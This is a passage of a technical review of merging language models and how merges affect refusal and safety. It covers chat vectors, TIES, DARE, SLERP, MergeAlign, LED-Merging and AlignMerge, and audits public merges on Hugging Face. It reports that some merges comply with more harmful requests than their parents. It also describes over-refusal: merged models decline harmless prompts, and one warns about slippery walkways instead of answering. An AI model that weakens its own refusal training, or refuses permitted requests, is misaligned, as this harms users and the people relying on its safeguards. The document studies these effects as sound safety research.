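and add the result to the base. Both merges then lie equally far from the base model, and any difference in their scores comes from which weights they change and in which direction. Running that test on written answers in the target language, as well as on multiple-choice questions, would show much more directly whether sign election helps a chat vector and a language delta work together.

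## What merging does to refusal and harmlessness

The comparisons so far mostly cover arithmetic, code, translation and multiple-choice questions. A merged model could do well on all of these and still help with requests that the original chat model would have refused. The chat vector contains much of the chat model's refusal training, so a merge that weakens the vector may also weaken refusal.

In controlled experiments, some merges weakened the refusal training, so the merged model complied with more harmful requests than its safest parent did. Others kept the training almost intact. In at least one experiment, refusal spread to prompts that another parent had learned to handle differently.

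### When refusal weakens

The simplest way to weaken refusal is to lower the chat vector's coefficient. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed instruct models with their own base models, so no second delta could interfere. A linear mix of the two equals the base model plus the chat vector scaled by the instruct model's share.

The researchers were mainly interested in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Chat training makes models overconfident, and the researchers wanted to undo this. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B, where a calibration error of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy exactly.

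| Coefficient of the chat vector | Instructions (IFEval) | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 19.4 | 42.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 75.1 | 41.4 | 0.43 |
| 1 (instruct model) | 77.1 | 39.8 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 58.8 | 29.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 0.67 |

Half the chat vector improved knowledge and calibration but kept only 47% of the gain in instruction following. An equal SLERP merge of Llama 3.1 8B kept about 24%. So half a chat vector can be weak even with nothing else in the merge, which may partly explain why unsafe answers rose when Huang and colleagues halved it for Chinese-LLaMA. The last row gives some idea of the damage from counting a chat vector twice. The model barely follows instructions, and its MMLU-Pro score is close to chance for ten options.

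Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on the mixes with coefficients from 0 to 1, though neither test measures refusal directly. On ToxiGen, which concerns implicit hate speech, toxicity rose as the coefficient fell. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, scores stayed about the same. One would expect this if the knowledge comes from pretraining and chat training mainly affects how the model uses it.

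Hu and colleagues point out that no mix was less safe than the base model, which anyone can download. This is only mildly reassuring, because a base model often fails to follow requests at all. A mix with the same toxicity score but better instruction following could be more useful to someone with harmful aims. They also warn that mixing in the base model could weaken refusal, and they recommend thorough safety testing before anyone uses such a model.

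A second parent can weaken refusal further. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) evaluated several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with domain expertise. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing harmful requests.

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged the chat vector of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the deltas of a mathematics model and a code model, all measured from the same base model. They recorded how often the original and merged models complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench. Before merging, the instruct model complied with 21.5% of the requests, the mathematics model with 42.0% and the code model with 61.3%.

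| Harmful requests the merge complied with (%) | Instruct + mathematics | Instruct + code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| TIES | 35.8 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 33.0 | 39.5 | 38.3 |
| Model Stock | 36.0 | 17.3 | 23.3 |

Most of the merges score between their parents, as dilution would predict. The compliance rate for TIES was 7 to 9 points higher than for task arithmetic in all three columns. The scores change in steps of a quarter of a point, which implies 400 requests and a standard error of about two points, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the chat-vector entries that lost the sign election may have supported refusal.

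A merge can also be less safe than all of its parents. Ma and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge two 13-billion-parameter models descended from Llama 2, a general chat model and a code model. The merged model complied with 37.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 28.3% for the chat model and 15.5% for the code model. The code model's low figure may partly reflect poor answers rather than refusals, but the merge was still clearly less safe than the chat model, so checking each parent for safety isn't enough.

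The merges with the mathematics model were also poor at mathematics. Both Llama 3 parents solved about 80% of GSM8K problems, but no merge of the two reached 60%. Some of the lost refusal may therefore come from a general loss of ability rather than a specific conflict between safety and mathematics.

### When refusal survives

The same chat vector retained almost all of its refusal behavior in a different merge. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces MergeAlign, which adds a domain delta $\delta_{\text{domain}}$ and the chat vector $\tau$ to the base model, each with coefficient 1.

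The chat vector came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The domain deltas came from two models that another team built by continuing to pretrain the same base, one on medicine and one on finance. Automatic judges labelled the answers to 659 prompts from a red-teaming exercise, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. The table gives the average score on each domain's tests and the share of safe answers. ORPO is a form of preference training, here applied to the domain model.

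| Model | Medicine: domain tests | Medicine: red-team prompts | Medicine: BeaverTails | Finance: domain tests | Finance: red-team prompts | Finance: BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | 61.4 | 29.7 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Domain model with ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 49.6 | 83.7 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 96.3 |
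| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

MergeAlign was about as safe as the instruct model and about as good as the domain models on their own tests. In trials, coefficients below 1 gave worse results. The comparison with ORPO doesn't show that merging is better than preference training with equally good data, because the ORPO run used 7,000 preference examples, whereas the chat vector contains the results of Meta's much larger training effort. Merging does give a small team access to that training.

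The paper also measured the merged model's distance from the domain model and from the instruct model, and found the two roughly equal. For a full-strength sum, these distances are $\|\tau\|$ and $\|\delta_{\text{domain}}\|$ respectively, so the two deltas are about the same size. Neither was large enough to dominate the other, which may be one reason the merge worked.

MergeAlign was less reliable with Qwen2.5. Adding the chat vector made a code model safer and hardly affected its coding, but it reduced both safety and mathematical ability in a mathematics model. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. Applying DARE with a drop rate of 50% improved both scores somewhat, but the merge still didn't work for mathematics.

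It is unknown whether the medical merge would refuse too much, for example by declining to discuss overdoses with a nurse, because the medical tests mostly check knowledge and classification. The researchers hope to test safety within each domain in later work. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes combining clinical expertise with intact safeguards as an open challenge.

Another way to keep the chat vector intact is to start from the chat model. Chat models can lose some of their safety when developers fine-tune them for a task. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging the models from before and after fine-tuning reduced this loss and still improved performance on the task. Both models contain the whole chat vector, so the average weakens only the delta from the later fine-tuning.

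### Safety and general ability from separate parents

Developers can also train a model for refusal separately and merge it with a general model. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared this with training one model on mixed data. They started from a version of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model that its developers hadn't optimised for safety. They trained one copy on safety data, one on general data and one on a mixture containing 15% safety data, then merged the first two.

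One of their merging methods was SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, which averages two models along an arc:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\theta_1\sin(\Omega-t\Omega)+\theta_2\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega},$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the two lists of weights and $t$ is the share of the second model. For small angles, this is almost the same as a linear merge. At an angle of one degree, an equal mix multiplies each model by 0.50002 instead of 0.5.

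The researchers translated harmful prompts into six languages and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The table shows the change in harmful answers relative to the starting model. It also shows the win rate, the share of 200 general prompts per language on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to the starting model's.

| Model | Harmful answers, instruction tuning | Win rate, instruction tuning | Harmful answers, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
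|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4% | 70.0% | −39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety data | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | −49.1% | 76.0% | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | −58.2% | 72.6% | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | −45.2% | 74.9% | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | −56.1% | 70.0% | −55.9% | 78.5% |

After DPO, the TIES merge reduced harmful answers more than any other merge, but its win rate was 7.4 points below the model trained on mixed data. SLERP and DARE-TIES were slightly safer than that model and had win rates 7 to 8 points higher, so they balanced safety and win rate better. After instruction tuning, TIES was the least safe of the four merges, so the safest merge method can change with the training method even when the starting model and data are the same.

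Aakanksha and colleagues emphasise the comparison with mixed data, but the safety parent alone is also a strong baseline. After DPO, it was safer than the TIES merge and had a win rate 11 points higher. The SLERP merge's win rate was 3 points higher than the safety parent's, but its harm reduction was 10 points lower. Merging was worthwhile only if the small gain in general quality mattered more than the loss in safety.

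SLERP reduced harm by 9 points more than the linear merge. A likelier reason than SLERP's arc is that the researchers let the mixing share vary across layers for every method except the linear merge. SLERP's shares also varied by layer in the MergeAlign experiments. The arc probably doesn't explain the advantage, because fine-tuned versions of one model tend to have nearly parallel weights, which makes SLERP almost linear.

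Applying DPO after merging the instruction-tuned models reduced harmful answers by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when DPO came before the merge, but the win rate was lower, at 74.0% instead of 78.0%. Preference training after a merge can restore some lost refusal behavior, but it requires the data and computation that merging was meant to save.

### When refusal displaces another ability

Strong refusal training can overwrite a more precise skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma 3 1B Instruct. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then merged the two with coefficients of 0.5 each.

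The grading model had about 9,000 training examples and the refusal model about 262,000. The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment in which both had 9,000.

| Model | Correct grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Correct grades, equal data (%) | Jailbreaks refused, equal data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
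| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

In the first experiment, every merged model kept most of the refusal behavior but lost almost all of the performance at grading how harmful prompts were. SLERP gave nearly the same results as the linear merge, because mergekit switches to a linear merge when weights are almost parallel. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so scores near zero suggest that the merged models usually didn't give a valid grade. They may still have contained some information about harmfulness without expressing it in the required form.

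The researchers' main explanation is that the two deltas differed in size. They were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal delta was 4 to 5 times as long in every layer. With equal coefficients, it supplied about 95% of the squared length of the sum. Where individual entries had opposite signs, the refusal delta's entry was larger 73.5% of the time. TIES and DARE-TIES deleted the grading delta's entry in those cases, which fits their lower grading scores.

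The experiment with equal data only partly supports this explanation. Using equal data cut the share of entries above 0.002 in the refusal delta from 0.10% to 0.002%, but three of the four methods still failed at grading. DARE-TIES recovered some grading ability but lost most of its refusal. The refusal model also became weaker with less data, so the experiments differ in more than the size of the entries.

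A simpler possibility is that the grading delta doesn't work at half strength. Coefficients of 0.5 halve both deltas, and Hu and colleagues' sweep shows how much a halved delta can lose even without interference. Adding half the grading delta alone to the starting model would test this. Choudhary and colleagues suggest a different control, scaling both deltas to the same length before merging.

The merged models also answered fewer harmless prompts. The original model answered 92.9% of them, the refusal parent 73.8%, and the merged models between 72.9% and 81.0%. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) likewise reports that existing merging methods don't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

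### Methods that protect safety during the merge

Hammoud and colleagues propose treating alignment as one of the skills that a merge should maximise. They generate synthetic examples for safety and for each domain, then add them to the data from which some merging methods learn their settings. This resembles adding refusal to the fitness function of the evolutionary searches described earlier, which left it out. The result depends on how well the examples cover the harmful requests users will make.

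LED-Merging, the method by Ma and colleagues, tries to keep safety and other skills in separate weights. For each task, it runs example questions and answers through the model and scores every weight by

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big|\theta\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)\big|,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it. The method selects weights that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If two tasks select the same weight, it removes that weight from both selections. It then adds only the selected entries of each delta, so no two deltas change the same weight.

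The Llama 3 merge with the code model kept useful coding ability and complied with 14.8% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 21.5% for the instruct model and 38.0% for task arithmetic. The merge with the mathematics model complied with 21.0% but solved only 49.9% of the GSM8K problems, so the instruct model was about as safe and much better at arithmetic.

In an experiment on Mistral 7B, the separation step, which removes shared weights, reduced the merged model's compliance with harmful requests from 63.0% to 16.0%, but also lowered its GSM8K score from 72.9% to 50.3%. The instruct parent scored 50.2% on GSM8K, so the safer merge kept almost none of the mathematics model's advantage on that test. It kept some on a harder mathematics test, where it scored 14.2% against the instruct model's 9.7%.

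AlignMerge, by Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, starts from an instruct model and measures the deltas $\Delta_k$ from there. It looks for a total change $v$ that minimises

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\|v-\Delta_k\|_G^2+\lambda_{\text{align}}\|P_Av\|_{F_A}^2+\lambda_{\text{bud}}\big[\max\{0,\,A_{\min}-A(\theta_{\text{chat}}+v)\}\big]^2.$$

The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists, measuring distance by how strongly each direction in the weights affects the model's outputs. The second penalises movement in directions that matter for safety prompts. $P_A$ picks out those directions, and $F_A$ measures how sensitive the model is along each one. The third applies only if an alignment score $A$ falls below a chosen minimum.

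The second term shrinks the specialists' deltas only in the directions it penalizes. If the first term has a sensitivity of 1 in some direction and the penalty has a strength of 4, the merge keeps $1/(1+4)$, or a fifth, of the average change there, compared with all of it in a direction with no penalty. The starting model already includes the chat vector at full strength, so the method only has to prevent later deltas from disturbing the chat vector's effects.

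Roy and colleagues merged specialists with a safety-tuned model in five model families. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Toxic answers (%) | Alignment score from a language-model judge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 18.4 | 7.4 | 73.5 |
| Safety-tuned model | 6.1 | 8.3 | 69.2 |
| Better specialist | 24.1 | 7.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 7.0 | 78.4 |
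| TIES | 17.6 | 7.6 | 78.2 |
| SafeMerge | 11.8 | 7.9 | 77.4 |
| Hammoud and colleagues' method | 10.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 8.4 | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the second term | 14.7 | 7.7 | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the third term | 13.9 | 7.8 | 79.0 |

The plain average had more toxic answers than the instruct model, even though one of the merged models was safety-tuned. Including a safe parent is therefore no guarantee of a safe merge. SafeMerge uses a simpler rule. It compares the task delta with the safety delta in each layer and replaces the task delta if their cosine is too low. (The table in *AlignMerge* labels Hammoud and colleagues' method "MergeAlign", but it is not the full-strength sum of a domain delta and a chat vector described above.)

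AlignMerge came close to the safety-tuned model on toxicity while keeping nearly all of the specialist models' reasoning ability. Removing either of its two protective terms raised toxicity by more than 5 points. The method is far more demanding than adding two deltas because it needs safety data, a second measure of sensitivity and preferably a safety-tuned parent.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on one alignment score, the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how cleanly a model's internal representations separate safe from unsafe prompts. AlignMerge optimises this index, so an improved score is weak evidence of safer behaviour. A model's representations could also separate the prompts cleanly while the model still answers the unsafe ones. The toxicity results are more convincing because they are based on the model's answers.

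### What automatic safety judges miss

A judge that checks only for harmful content will usually rate nonsense as safe. Ma and colleagues found merged models that repeated the same phrase or no longer followed instructions. They left some of these models out of the safety comparison, because a model that can't answer anything scores well on safety without having learned to refuse. The problem is harder to spot in a merged model that breaks only on some prompts.

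Suppose that a merge gives harmful answers to 15% of harmful requests, but only half of its answers are coherent. If all the harmful answers are among the coherent ones, the model is harmful in

$$\frac{0.15}{0.50}=30\%$$

of the cases where it gives a usable answer. A different merge that always answers coherently and is harmful 20% of the time looks worse on the first measure but is safer on the second. Safety scores are therefore easier to interpret next to the share of coherent answers.

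Measured safety also depends heavily on the choice of prompts and judge. In the MergeAlign experiments, one judge rated 70.9% of the Llama 3 base model's answers to BeaverTails prompts safe, even though the model had no safety training. A different judge rated only 22.6% of its answers to the red-team prompts safe. Both the prompts and the judge changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference. Still, a score of 70% on BeaverTails is not evidence of safety training, and the red-team test separates the models much better.

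Harmfulness judges also give full marks to excessive refusal. In one MergeAlign example, the models were asked how to make a walkway slippery. The domain model explained how, and the merged model warned that slippery walkways cause falls. A model that responded this way to everything would be penalised on Choudhary and colleagues' test of harmless prompts, but not on HarmBench or the safety tests for MergeAlign.

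### Chat vectors and separate safety training

The results from experiments with separate safety training don't apply directly to chat vectors. Aakanksha and colleagues could reduce harm by raising the share of the safety model, though this lowered general performance somewhat. A chat vector combines refusal with instruction following, format and style, so its coefficient scales all of them together. Raising the coefficient above 1 to get more refusal would also risk the damage that Hu and colleagues measured.

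The collapse in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment also concerns a separate refusal delta. The chat vector was part of the starting model and had no coefficient in the merge. When a chat vector is merged with a language delta, the imbalance may often be reversed, because continued pretraining can make the language delta much longer. This would put refusal at risk. A chat vector can still displace another ability, as when Chinese-LLaMA answered most of the safety prompts in English.

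The best evidence on chat vectors comes from MergeAlign and from Ma and colleagues' baseline merges, because both used the difference between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model. MergeAlign barely changed the instruct model's safety scores, while task arithmetic in Ma and colleagues' experiments raised compliance with harmful requests by 5 to 17 points. The safety tests differ too much to compare these scores directly.

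One possible reason is the strength of the chat vector. MergeAlign used a coefficient of 1, and smaller values worked less well. Ma and colleagues chose their settings by grid search, which may have favoured other values. The other parents' training may matter too. A code model that has learned to comply with nearly every request brings that tendency into the merge, where it competes with refusal, whereas continued pretraining on medical text reinforces compliance less. The Qwen2.5 results only partly fit this explanation, since the chat vector worked with the code model but failed with the mathematics model.

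A small experiment could separate these explanations by adding the Llama 3 chat vector at full strength to two code models, one with continued pretraining only and one that had also learned to follow instructions without safety training. If only the second merge complied with harmful requests more often, the parent's instruction training would be the more likely cause. If both merges stayed safe, the more likely cause would be the coefficients used in the earlier merges.

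Merges that add a language also have to be tested in that language. In Aakanksha and colleagues' TIES merge after instruction tuning, harmful answers fell by 57.5% in English but by 33.1% in Spanish, even though the parent models had safety data in both languages. The gap may be larger with a chat vector trained mostly on English. None of the experiments with TIES or DARE measured refusal in a merge of a chat vector and a language delta.

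## How public merges are built and checked

Anyone with a laptop and a Hugging Face account can merge open-weight models and publish the result. The builder downloads two or more models derived from the same base model, writes the settings in a text file, runs a merging program and uploads the new weights with a description called a model card. None of these steps requires testing, so users depend on the builder to measure the merge's safety and report the results.

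### From recipe to published model

Many builders use mergekit, which Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues designed for people with no coding experience (*Arcee's MergeKit*, 2024). A setting in its recipe file can apply to the whole model, apply to one kind of component, or change gradually from the first layer to the last. Because the recipe is short, other people can copy it and swap in different parent models.

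Merging needs little computing power, because each matrix in the merged model depends only on the matching matrices in the parents. Mergekit loads the matrices it needs for the current step and then discards them. In 16-bit precision, three models with 8 billion parameters each take 48 GB, but a typical large matrix inside a layer takes about 0.1 GB per model. The program therefore runs on a laptop with no graphics processor and limited memory.

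Goddard and colleagues also built a web interface. The user uploads a recipe, enters an access token and a name for the new model, and clicks a button. The interface then uploads the finished merge to Hugging Face, so a merge can be public before anyone has tried it.

As an example, Goddard and colleagues combined a chat vector with a domain delta by merging the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with Meditron-7B, which other researchers had made by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on medical text. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the linear merge scored 36.7 and SLERP 36.9, ahead of the chat model (35.5) and Meditron (24.1). TIES scored 32.3 and DARE-TIES 27.6. Goddard and colleagues write that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests, but their DARE-TIES merge scored 36.4 on US medical licensing exam questions, below Meditron's 38.4. None of their six benchmarks measures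 refusal, although the chat model had refusal training.

### Counts and the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2024, Goddard and colleagues reported that people had used mergekit to merge thousands of models. In November 2025, Sigrist and Waldis also put the number of merged models on Hugging Face in the thousands, in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*. Both figures give only an order of magnitude.

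Public merges are hard to count exactly because Hugging Face doesn't label them consistently. It lists rinna's *Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B Instruct*, a Japanese model, as a merge, but lists AI Singapore's *Llama3.1 8B CPT SEA-LIONv3 Instruct* as a fine-tuned model. A count based on these labels would miss the second model, even though its developers merged models three times to make it.

For about two years, builders could have their merges tested on the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Fourrier, a Hugging Face researcher who worked on it, the leaderboard covered 11,000 open models in total. Each version used the same tests for every model and ranked the models publicly by score. This rewarded merging, because a builder could try for a higher rank without paying for training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that some merges reached the top. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard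 Archive* holds results up to July 2024 from an earlier version, which used different tests. On 14 March 2025, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard had been retired and recommended several community leaderboards instead.

The leaderboard's last set of benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. It didn't cover refusals, so a merge that had lost its refusal training could rank as high as one that had kept it. Users lost an independent check on ability when the leaderboard was retired, so they now rely more on the test results that builders report themselves.

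### Japanese models with added chat vectors

On 1 May 2024, the Japanese company rinna released Llama 3 Youko 8B, a version of Llama 3 with continued pretraining on Japanese text. The Hugging Face user aixsatoshi soon published *Llama-3-youko-8b-instruct-chatvector*, which adds Meta's chat vector to that model. In July, rinna released its own instruct versions, *Llama 3 Youko 8B Instruct* and *Llama 3 Youko 70B Instruct*. The company used the same approach in 2025 for two models based on Qwen2.5, the Bakeneko instruct model and *QwQ Bakeneko 32B*. QwQ Bakeneko 32B adds the delta of QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba trained to reason at length before answering.

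| Merge | Starting model | Delta added | Coefficient | Preference training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aixsatoshi's Youko 8B | Japanese base model | Llama 3 chat vector | 0.8 | None described |
| Youko 8B Instruct | Japanese model after instruction tuning | Llama 3 chat vector | 0.5 | DPO |
| Youko 70B Instruct | Japanese model after instruction tuning | Llama 3 chat vector | 0.5 | None |
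| Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B Instruct | Japanese base model | Qwen2.5 chat vector | 1.0 | SimPO |
| QwQ Bakeneko 32B | Japanese base model | QwQ minus the Qwen2.5 base | 0.8 | ORPO |

All five merges are plain additions, with no pruning or sign election. rinna added half the chat vector to Japanese models it had already tuned to follow instructions, and 0.8 or more of it to models it hadn't. Huang and colleagues' results for Chinese-LLaMA support this pattern, since half a chat vector was enough for the tuned model but left the untuned one weak and much less safe. rinna doesn't report scores for other coefficients in its model cards.

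rinna left the embedding layer out of all its additions, even though the models kept their original vocabularies and the matrices matched in size. The markers that separate the turns of a conversation therefore kept the vectors they had in the Japanese model. For Youko, instruction tuning had already trained these markers. In the Bakeneko models, they had only the vectors of a base model until preference training could adjust them.

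The text on both Bakeneko cards describes subtracting the instruct or reasoning model from the base, which is backwards. The formula below the text has the right order. Anyone who followed the text would subtract the chat vector from the Japanese model instead of adding it.

For the QwQ merge, rinna published a comparison with the parents. On a set of Japanese benchmarks, the final model scored 78.3 and QwQ-32B scored 76.1. On the first turn of a Japanese conversation test, they scored 8.81 and 8.58 out of 10. However, rinna had trained the merged model on 1,300 further examples, so the merge may not account for all of the gain. The Japanese base model scored 79.2 on the benchmarks, below the original Qwen2.5 base at 79.5, so these benchmarks don't show what the language delta contributed.

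None of rinna's model cards includes a safety test. Judging by its name, one of the datasets used to tune Youko 8B is a Japanese translation of a collection about helpfulness and harmlessness, so this parent model may have learned some refusal of its own. The card doesn't show how much of Meta's refusal training survived at half strength. rinna warns that both Youko instruct models repeat themselves more than their base models, and it recommends using a repetition penalty. Ordinary benchmark scores can miss this problem.

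### Three merges in one Southeast Asian model

Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the longer history of AI Singapore's model in *SEA-LION*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens, 55% of them in Southeast Asian languages. The starting model already contained the chat vector, but continued pretraining largely undid its effect. The score for following English instructions fell from 77.0 to 16.6, close to the 12.7 of Meta's base model. (These scores come from separate comparisons, so the prompts may have had different formats.) Starting from a chat model therefore doesn't guarantee that chat behaviour, including refusal, will survive heavy training on a new language.

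The researchers then tuned the model in two stages, first on mostly English instructions and then on Southeast Asian ones, and merged three times:

1. They used DARE-TIES to merge the models from the two tuning stages, with the continued-pretraining model as the reference.
2. They added three chat models to the result: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older SEA-LION model and SuperNova-Lite, a model from the company Arcee. The method, Consensus TA, keeps only entries that matter to several of the deltas.
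3. After preference training with SimPO, they merged the models from before and after it using DELLA-linear, a version of DELLA without sign election. The reference was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Every merge used a weight of 1 and a density of 1. That density prunes nothing, so DARE-TIES only performs sign election and DELLA-linear becomes task arithmetic.

| Stage | Tamil tasks | Vietnamese tasks | Thai conversation | English instructions |
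|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.4 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 77.0 |
| Second tuning stage | 44.8 | 55.2 | 47.0 | 78.8 |
| First merge | 46.6 | 56.8 | 50.3 | 76.2 |
| Second merge | 35.4 | 52.6 | 58.9 | 82.6 |
| Preference training | 26.4 | 51.7 | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| Final merge | 43.6 | 61.5 | 65.1 | 80.4 |

The second merge cost the model 11 points in Tamil, and the choice of reference may explain why. Ng and colleagues describe merging the chat models into the first merge, which implies that the first merge was the reference. If $d$ is everything that separates that model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including its language training, then the chat model's delta is

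$$\theta_{\text{chat}}-(\theta_{\text{chat}}+d)=-d.$$

Adding this delta removes language training, just as adding a language model's delta removes the chat vector when that delta is measured from a chat model. Consensus TA would apply only part of the subtraction, which fits the partial loss in Tamil.

The final merge may have reversed the damage by a similar accident. Let $m$ be the difference between the second merge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and let $a$ be the change from preference training. Adding both models' deltas at full strength gives

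$$\theta_{\text{chat}}+m+(m+a)=\theta_{\text{chat}}+2m+a.$$

Doubling $m$ would strengthen a language delta that the second merge had weakened. If mergekit instead normalised the weights, the result would be $\theta_{\text{chat}}+m+\tfrac12a$, the average of the two parents. The final model did much better in Tamil and Vietnamese than either parent, which doubling explains more easily than averaging does.

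Ng and colleagues' version for Google's Gemma 2 shows why a recipe needs to specify whether the weights are normalised. They first added Google's chat model and their own tuned model to the Gemma 2 base. The result averaged 69.3 on their Southeast Asian benchmark, compared with 66.7 for their tuned model and 55.3 for Google's chat model. They then made the final merge from four models: this first merge, a copy of it after preference training, a chat model called FuseChat, and their continued-pretraining model. The first two contain Google's chat vector, and FuseChat presumably does too, so at a weight of 1 without normalisation, the final model could contain three chat vectors. But it scored 81.9 for following English instructions, whereas a doubled chat vector badly damaged Gemma 3 in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The final merge was therefore probably normalised, although the paper gives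 a weight of 1 for every merge.

The paper evaluates abilities, and the benchmark's toxicity task tests whether the model recognises toxic text, not whether it writes any. AI Singapore warns in the model card that the model has not been aligned for safety and that users should do their own safety training. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta did train to refuse, contributed to two of the three merges. The model may therefore refuse often or rarely, and users would have to measure this to find out.

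### Student merges with a safety parent

In 2026, several student groups on one university course merged four versions of Qwen3-1.7B that specialised in mathematics, general knowledge, multilingual tasks and safety. FriendliAI's *group model*, a hosted copy of one group's model card, lists a DARE-TIES merge of four such models. Another group also used DARE-TIES, keeping 53% of each delta and weighting the mathematics model at 0.35, the general-knowledge and multilingual models at 0.25 each, and the safety model at 0.15.

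The card for cs-552-2026-claude-bots' *group_model* is more informative because the recipe includes comments explaining each choice. The group used TIES with a density of 0.34 for the safety parent and 0.58 to 0.90 for the others. According to a comment, the lower density prevents excessive refusals while preserving alignment.

That effect is doubtful, because TIES keeps the largest entries. If a delta's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 34% hold about 82% of its squared length, so trimming the other 66% removes only about 18%. The group also gave the safety parent lower weights, between 0.72 and 0.82, but turned on normalisation. If mergekit takes a weighted average of the entries that agree with the elected sign, as in the original method, a safety entry that is the only one in its average enters the merge at full size whatever its weight. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment,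 the TIES merge answered about as few harmless prompts as the refusal model.

Another comment calls Qwen3-1.7B the original pretrained base model, but it is a chat model with preference training. It is still a sensible reference if all four groups of skills were trained from it, but the merged model then also inherits its refusal training, which the settings for the safety parent don't control. The recipe also sets a pruning threshold of 0.015 to remove very small changes. In WizardLM's chat vector, 80% of the entries were below 0.0016 in size, so this threshold would delete nearly all of a similar delta if the program applied it literally.

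The card includes no test results, so readers can't tell from it whether the merge refuses too much, too little or about right. These are small models from a course exercise, and their builders may have tested them elsewhere. Running even a few hundred prompts through the safety parent, the reference and the merge would have shown whether the chosen density worked.

### What later merges inherit

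Published merges are often merged again. Hugging Face lists four merges built on rinna's Bakeneko instruct model. According to Featherless' *qwen2.5 bakeneko 32b instruct v2*, rinna made the next version by merging the instruct model with QwQ Bakeneko and then doing more preference training. That version combines two added deltas and three rounds of preference training, and a change in its refusal behavior could come from any of them.

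A parent model can already lack refusal behavior even if its name doesn't indicate this. For example, the training settings for the fine-tuned model *EVA Qwen2.5 32B v0.1* include two datasets whose file names indicate that someone had filtered out refusals. Filtering leaves those datasets with few examples of declining harmful requests, though it doesn't teach a model to comply with them. Someone who picks such a model for its writing style may not notice the filtering unless they read the training settings.

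Chat templates also cause problems in later merges. QwQ Bakeneko expects QwQ's template, while the Bakeneko instruct model uses the Qwen2.5 format, so merging them combines models trained on different prompt formats. The small DARE merge by anirvankrishna specifies its chat template in the recipe. The student group's TIES recipe has its tokenizer and template lines disabled.

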